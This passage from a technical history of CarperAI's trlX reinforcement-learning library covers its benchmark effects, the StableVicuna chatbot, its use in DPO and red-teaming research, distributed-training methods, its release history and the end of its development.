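| Before tuning | 72.0% | 25.9% | 48.5% |
| SFT | 50.5% | 4.1% | 37.8% |
| SFT, then PPO | 52.9% | 3.7% | 38.3% |
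| PPO alone | 61.8% | 22.7% | 46.8% |
| ILQL | 70.9% | 25.1% | 48.2% |

Havrilla and colleagues conclude that the tax comes mainly from SFT. The averages support this, since SFT lowered scores by nearly 11 points, PPO alone lowered them by less than 2, and PPO after SFT recovered almost none of the loss. But they also describe the effect of reinforcement learning alone as negligible, and it was not negligible on LAMBADA. PPO alone lowered the 20-billion-parameter model's score there by 10 points, almost half the drop from SFT. At 6.9 billion parameters, PPO alone instead raised the LAMBADA score from 56.4 to 60.5 per cent.

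It's also doubtful that SFT itself is to blame. The SFT runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, while PPO used between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 8 × 10⁻⁶, trained only eight layers and had a KL penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. Any of these differences could have protected the benchmark scores. An SFT run with a lower learning rate and most layers frozen would have been a fairer comparison. The collapse on TriviaQA may also exaggerate the damage, because a model trained to chat may be able to answer a question but not in the short form the benchmark expects.

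ILQL appears to perform best, winning at least 60 per cent of human comparisons with almost no loss on the benchmarks. However, these two results may describe different systems, because ILQL needs trlX's own sampler for its full effect and Havrilla and colleagues do not say whether the benchmark program used it. If it did not, the benchmark scores belong to a model without the part that steers it towards helpful replies. PPO without SFT has benchmark scores but no reported human win rate, so it is unclear whether it would also produce a good assistant.

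### StableVicuna

The best-known model trained with trlX is StableVicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters. Stability AI released it in April 2023 as "the first large-scale open source chatbot" trained with RLHF. It was far smaller than the model CarperAI had planned in 2022. Duy Phung of CarperAI built it from Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

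Phung's training followed the usual three stages. The supervised stage used three datasets:

- OpenAssistant Conversations, with 161,443 messages that volunteers and other contributors wrote in 35 languages
- GPT4All, with 437,605 prompts and responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo
- Alpaca, with 52,000 instructions and answers from text-davinci-003

According to Stability AI, the reward model was trained on about 517,000 human preferences. Two thirds of them (348,718) came from Stanford Human Preferences, which records collective preferences among answers to questions on subjects from cooking to philosophy. Nearly all the rest came from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and OpenAssistant supplied 7,213. The model card, CarperAI's *StableVicuna-13B*, differs on some details. It lists 385,000 Stanford preferences and names GPT-4 as the source of the GPT4All responses.

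The card lists a starting KL coefficient of 0.1 for the PPO stage, which is ten to twenty times the values in the replications, and a clip range of 0.2. It also lists reward scaling as off, although Havrilla and colleagues found that it helped.

It is unknown how much PPO improved StableVicuna, because neither the announcement nor the model card describes a comparison with the same model just before PPO. Stability AI did compare StableVicuna with other open chatbots on benchmarks, and it was on par with them, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI's new open-source chatbot uses ChatGPT's special sauce* (2023). CarperAI states in the model card that it had not studied how the fine-tuning affected toxicity.

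StableVicuna, the best-known chatbot trained with trlX, was only partly open source. CarperAI published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so users had to obtain LLaMA from Meta and add the two together. The licences ruled out commercial use. The European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna*, last updated in September 2025, found that the developers had published code for combining the weights but not for the training itself, and that no paper describes the model. Outsiders therefore could not simply rerun the training, even though trlX was public.

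### Uses by other researchers

*Direct Preference Optimization* used trlX in its experiments and tested models trained with it. The paper introduced DPO, which replaces the reward model's score in the pairwise loss with β log(π/π_ref), so that the policy learns directly from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The paper's summariser started from CarperAI's SFT model, and volunteers preferred its summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time.

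PPO was also a baseline on the sentiment task, in two versions. The first was an off-the-shelf implementation, for which the paper cites trlX 0.6.0, though its appendix calls that run "TRL". The second added reward normalisation, larger batches and further tuning to improve the results, which fits what Havrilla and colleagues say about PPO's sensitivity to these settings. DPO reached higher reward than either version at the same distance from the reference model.

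*Tiny Refinements Elicit Resilience* (2024) used trlX to train two language models with separate rewards, which the library was not built to do. One model played the attacker in red-teaming, the practice of looking for prompts that make a model misbehave, and the other, called the sentinel, defended against it. The researchers had to change how trlX's PPO code collected rewards, prepared data and updated weights. They tried both separate critics and a shared critic for the two models. These changes required access to the training loop, which a paid interface to a finished model would not have provided.

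CarperAI's supervised fine-tuned (SFT) summariser seems to have been more useful to others than the version trained with PPO. An undated listing of CarperAI's models on Hugging Face shows about 1,370 downloads for the SFT version and 38 for the PPO version. Download counts don't measure quality, but researchers need an SFT model to test a new method against PPO, as *Direct Preference Optimization* did.

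## Distributed training, releases and the end of development

Freezing layers and using LoRA reduce the memory training needs, but trlX users still had to spread the larger models over several GPUs. The method depended on their choice of back end, either Hugging Face Accelerate for models of up to about 20 billion parameters or NVIDIA NeMo for larger ones.

### Ways of splitting a model

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes different texts. The GPUs average their gradients after each batch, so the copies stay identical. Eight GPUs can process nearly eight times as many texts as one in the same time, but this doesn't reduce the memory each one needs. Training all of GPT-J's weights takes 96 GB per GPU, so data parallelism alone is not enough on 80 GB cards.

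ZeRO, the sharding method in DeepSpeed, cuts this duplication by giving each GPU only a share of the stored numbers. Stage 1 of ZeRO divides the optimizer state, stage 2 also divides the gradients, and stage 3 also divides the weights. In mixed precision, GPT-J's weights and gradients take 12 GB each, and its optimizer state, including the 32-bit master weights, takes 72 GB. With seven GPUs, each one holds:

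| Method | Weights | Gradients | Optimizer state | Total per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 12 GB | 12 GB | 72 GB | 96 GB |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 12 GB | 12 GB | 10.3 GB | 34.3 GB |
| ZeRO stage 2 | 12 GB | 1.7 GB | 10.3 GB | 24 GB |
| ZeRO stage 3 | 1.7 GB | 1.7 GB | 10.3 GB | 13.7 GB |

Stage 3 saves the most memory, but before a GPU can run a layer, it has to collect the layer's missing weights from the other GPUs. This is tolerable in a learning step, which processes all the tokens in a batch together, but a rollout runs the model once for each new token. With a 20-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, each GPU would receive about 35 GB of weights per token, or 3.5 terabytes for a batch of 100-token replies, unless the program gathered the weights beforehand.

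Tensor parallelism divides the calculation inside each layer. For example, four GPUs can split a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix into strips of 1,024 columns. Each GPU multiplies the same input by its own strip to get a quarter of the output, and the GPUs combine their results. The weights stay on their GPUs, but the GPUs have to exchange results in every layer, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism within one machine, where the connections are fastest.

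Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers. A GPU passes on only the output of its last layer, so this works well between machines, but it can leave GPUs idle. If a batch goes through four GPUs in one piece, three of them are always waiting. Cutting the batch into m pieces lets the GPUs work on different pieces at once. With p GPUs, the idle share of the time is then

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

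With pipeline parallelism across four GPUs, each GPU is idle 75 per cent of the time if the batch is processed in one piece, and about 16 per cent if it is split into 16 pieces. Havrilla and colleagues wrote that TRL had only "naive" pipeline parallelism, which let it run larger models, but far less efficiently.

Sequence parallelism splits the text across GPUs. If four GPUs share 2,048 tokens, each stores the activations for 512 of them. In Megatron, NVIDIA's code for training very large models, this complements tensor parallelism by dividing steps such as normalisation, which every GPU would otherwise repeat for the whole text.

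Developers can combine these methods. For example, 64 GPUs could hold two copies of a 70-billion-parameter model. Each copy would be split into four pipeline stages, and eight GPUs would share every layer in a stage. Each GPU would then hold 1/32 of a copy, or 35 GB of the 1,120 GB that full training takes.

### Accelerate and NeMo

Accelerate is a Hugging Face library that runs ordinary PyTorch code on several GPUs. trlX used it with DeepSpeed, so this back end offered data parallelism and ZeRO and worked with most of the language models on Hugging Face's site. Havrilla and colleagues write that they could "comfortably" use it to train models of up to 20 billion parameters on a single node (one machine, typically with eight GPUs). Training all the parameters of a model that size would take 75 GB per GPU under ZeRO stage 2, leaving almost no memory for activations on an 80 GB card. Stage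 3 would reduce this to 40 GB, and freezing layers would reduce it further.

A fully trainable 70-billion-parameter model does not fit on such a machine, because its eight 80 GB cards have only 640 GB of memory in total. For models this large, trlX had a second set of trainers built on NeMo, NVIDIA's model-building toolkit, which uses Megatron for tensor, pipeline and sequence parallelism.

Havrilla and colleagues also name EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX library as a back end for users with several machines. CarperAI lists only Accelerate and NeMo in the README and does not mention a GPT-NeoX back end in the release notes, so that integration may never have reached the public version. For users with a single GPU, Havrilla and colleagues recommend plain PyTorch with a Hydra model, LoRA and 8-bit Adam, which stores each of Adam's two averages in 1 byte instead of 4.

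### Seven GPUs for training and one for scoring

The GPT-J dialogue example in trlX's documentation uses the Accelerate back end on eight A100s. The launch command selects ZeRO stage 2 for seven of them, so each has all of GPT-J's weights and can generate replies without fetching weights from the others. The seven GPUs reply to different prompts and send the texts to the eighth, where the reward model scores them. Each training GPU then computes gradients on its own texts. The seven combine these gradients, and each updates its seventh of the weights and sends the updated weights to the other six.

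This arrangement keeps a GPT-J reward model, which takes up 12 GB, off the training GPUs. But an eighth of the machine does little for much of the time, because scoring a text takes one pass through the model, while writing it takes one pass per token. Users could instead run the reward model on another machine through Triton, NVIDIA's software for serving models.

Generation is slow because at each step the GPU reads all of the model's weights from its memory, whether it is adding a token to one text or to 64. Larger batches therefore make generation much more efficient. They also fit in memory more easily during generation than during learning, because the program stores no gradients and no activations for a backward pass. trlX let users set the batch sizes for generation and learning separately. In the README's examples, chunk_size controls how many texts each GPU writes at once, and batch_size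 controls how many it learns from at once.

With the tenfold rollout time and four learning passes per batch mentioned earlier, generation takes roughly 71 per cent of training time in the worst case (10 of every 14 units). Doubling the speed of generation would then shorten training by about 36 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for doubling the speed of learning.

### The comparison with DeepSpeed-Chat

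In 2023 Microsoft's DeepSpeed team released DeepSpeed-Chat, a package for the same three-stage training. Havrilla and colleagues compared the speed of PPO in the two libraries, in samples per second per GPU, on OPT, a family of open models from Meta.

| Model | DeepSpeed-Chat | trlX | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2.1 | 2.0 | Same settings in both |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.44 | 0.41 | Same settings in both |
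| OPT 30B | 0.14 | 0.12 | DeepSpeed-Chat: LoRA; trlX: all |
| OPT 66B | 0.076 | 0.043 | DeepSpeed-Chat: LoRA; trlX: half |

trlX was 5 per cent slower on the smallest model and 7 per cent slower on the next. At the speeds for OPT 6.7B, eight GPUs would get through 131,900 samples in about 11.2 hours with trlX and 10.4 hours with DeepSpeed-Chat. Few users would choose a library on that difference, so it was fair of Havrilla and colleagues to call trlX competitive at these sizes.

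The gap widens to 14 per cent at 30 billion parameters and 43 per cent at 66 billion, but the two libraries trained these models differently. DeepSpeed-Chat used LoRA, which leaves room in memory for larger batches. trlX trained all of the 30-billion-parameter model and half of the 66-billion-parameter model. Some of the gap must come from this extra work, but we can't tell how much from the table.

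Havrilla and colleagues also did not time DeepSpeed-Chat on the two larger models. They calculated its speeds from training times its developers had published, giving the example of 131,900 samples in 4 hours on 64 GPUs. That is 0.14 samples per second per GPU, the figure for the 30-billion-parameter model. The 0.076 for the largest model implies a run of about 7.5 hours with the same number of samples and GPUs, but they do not mention that run time.

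The 66-billion-parameter run is also the best published evidence for the claim that trlX could train models "up to and exceeding 70 billion parameters". It shows that PPO ran at close to that size with half of the weights frozen. However, the run measured speed, not whether training improved the model, and the human preference results and benchmark scores cover models only up to 20 billion parameters. Havrilla and colleagues write that they trained models of up to 70 billion parameters with the multi-machine back ends, but they report no results from those models and do not say whether they used PPO or ILQL. They describe no run above 70 billion parameters.

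### Six releases in under a year

CarperAI published six numbered releases of trlX. Ecosyste.ms reproduces the notes for all of them but gives only approximate ages, such as "about 3 years ago". The only exact date available is 22 February 2023, when von Werra, Tow and colleagues (2023) deposited version 0.5.0 in the research archive Zenodo under the title *CarperAI/trlx*. The other dates in the table are estimates.

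| Release | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| v0.2 | Late 2022 | Hydra models and a simpler interface |
| v0.3 | Late 2022 | Automated searches for good settings, optional reward scaling |
| v0.4 | January or February 2023 | T5 models, LoRA, 8-bit Adam, the summarisation example |
| v0.5.0 | 22 February 2023 | ILQL on NeMo, the dialogue example |
| v0.6.0 | Probably spring 2023 | PPO for LLaMA, ILQL for T5 |
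| v0.7.0 | Probably June 2023 | PPO and supervised fine-tuning on NeMo |

The estimate for v0.4 is based on developers' test reports on LoRA, which Weights & Biases dates to January 2023. Weights & Biases also lists a report from March or April on a fix that went into v0.6.0. The evidence for v0.7.0 is weaker. Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues cite a Zenodo software deposit from June 2023, which fits that release but does not name it.

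The last release was the first to include PPO on NeMo. Until then, users of the numbered releases could train models too large for Accelerate only with ILQL.

In the v0.2 release notes, the developers describe Hydra models as "20x faster than vanilla PPO" but give no measurements. Sharing layers with the reference model can hardly explain such a speed-up where generation takes most of the time. In the worst case above, even making learning instantaneous would only reduce the total from 14 units of time to 10, a speed-up of 1.4. The developers may have been comparing Hydra with a much slower setup, such as one that had to move models in and out of GPU memory. For v0.4, they report smaller gains: about 30 per cent less memory and 20 per cent less time with LoRA, and 15 per cent less memory with 8-bit Adam in one example.

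The developers also kept correcting trlX's PPO implementation. They fixed an inaccuracy in the probability ratio in v0.4, the divergence used to adjust the KL penalty in v0.6.0, and a bug in the logarithm of the ratio in v0.7.0. The ratio determines when PPO clips an update, so results from different versions may not be comparable. The DPO paper cites version 0.6.0 for its off-the-shelf PPO baseline, so that baseline probably lacked the v0.7.0 fix. The release notes do not indicate how much the bug affected training.

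v0.7.0 also seems to have answered the request, mentioned earlier, to let LoRA models do without a second set of upper layers. The release notes list a memory optimisation under the number of that request. Yet Good First Issue's *Repository Issues*, a directory of tasks for new contributors, still showed the request as open in July 2026.

### The last push

Work continued for some months after v0.7.0 without another release. Ecosyste.ms records the last push (upload of changes) on 8 January 2024, and Good First Issue still listed that date when it indexed the repository in July 2026.

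Ecosyste.ms credits six of trlX's 57 contributors with 231 of its 337 commits, more than two thirds, so the project depended on a small group. In a later twelve-month period, Ecosyste.ms counted seven new issues and one pull request (a proposed code change). None received a comment, and nobody merged the pull request. Ninety-nine issues were open.

People still kept bookmarking the repository with GitHub stars. It had 4,592 stars in March 2025, and an undated SourcePulse listing, *trlx by CarperAI*, shows 4,741. Users rarely remove stars, so the count is a poor guide to how many people still run the code. As of March 2025, CarperAI had not archived the repository. Archiving would have made it read-only and shown visitors that work had ended.

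CarperAI does not explain in the README or the release notes why development stopped, and no public statement about it has been found. A few developers' job changes are on record. The biography for a December 2023 talk on the work of Havrilla and colleagues lists Castricato as a research scientist at EleutherAI and a former team lead at CarperAI. About three months later, Interconnects introduced Castricato as being from both Synth Labs and EleutherAI. Aman Tiwari, another author of the trlX paper, was by then an independent researcher. Neither is on record as linking these changes to the end of trlX.

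### Newer algorithms and the libraries now in use

trlX never gained DPO, which needs neither a reward model nor rollouts. The method became public in May 2023, around the time of the last release. CarperAI updated the README late enough to cite the trlX paper of December 2023, but still listed only PPO and ILQL as its reinforcement learning algorithms, and none of the release notes mention DPO.

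TRL, which Castricato had found abandoned in 2021, does support DPO, and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documents it. In March 2026 Hugging Face released version 1.0 of TRL, which had more than 75 training methods. The library was being downloaded about 3 million times a month. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) compares TRL with eight other libraries, but not with trlX.

According to Hugging Face, PPO was once standard, but methods such as DPO then made the reward model and the rollout seem optional. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and similar methods later brought rollouts back, often replacing the reward model with an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether a mathematical answer is correct.

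GRPO has no critic. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are correct and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Dropping the critic saves memory, but needing several answers per prompt makes fast generation even more important.

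OpenRLHF and veRL, two libraries built for large-scale training, use a separate text-generation program for the rollout. OpenRLHF uses vLLM, which can split a model by tensor parallelism, and trains with DeepSpeed. veRL can train with Megatron, as trlX's NeMo back end did, and has run with models of 671 billion parameters. Both support PPO and GRPO, but only OpenRLHF supports DPO. Both are also more complicated to set up, a burden Hugging Face rates as high for OpenRLHF and very high for veRL. The two libraries compete with Hugging Face's own TRL, though Hugging Face also rates TRL below both on scale because TRL has no tensor parallelism of its own.

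TRL's developers also organise their code differently from trlX's. In trlX, the trainers for each back end inherited from a base trainer, and at first an "orchestrator" managed rollouts. The developers removed the orchestrator from the interface in v0.5.0, months after the first release, although Havrilla and colleagues still describe it in their paper. Hugging Face now prefers to duplicate code between TRL's trainers rather than build them on a shared design, because new algorithms have repeatedly made such designs obsolete.

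In March 2026, GRPO in TRL still mostly alternated between generating texts and training on them, so each step had to wait for the other. Hugging Face had an early design for running both at the same time on separate GPUs, as some other libraries already did. The policy would then train on texts generated by a slightly older version of itself, so the design records which version generated each text.
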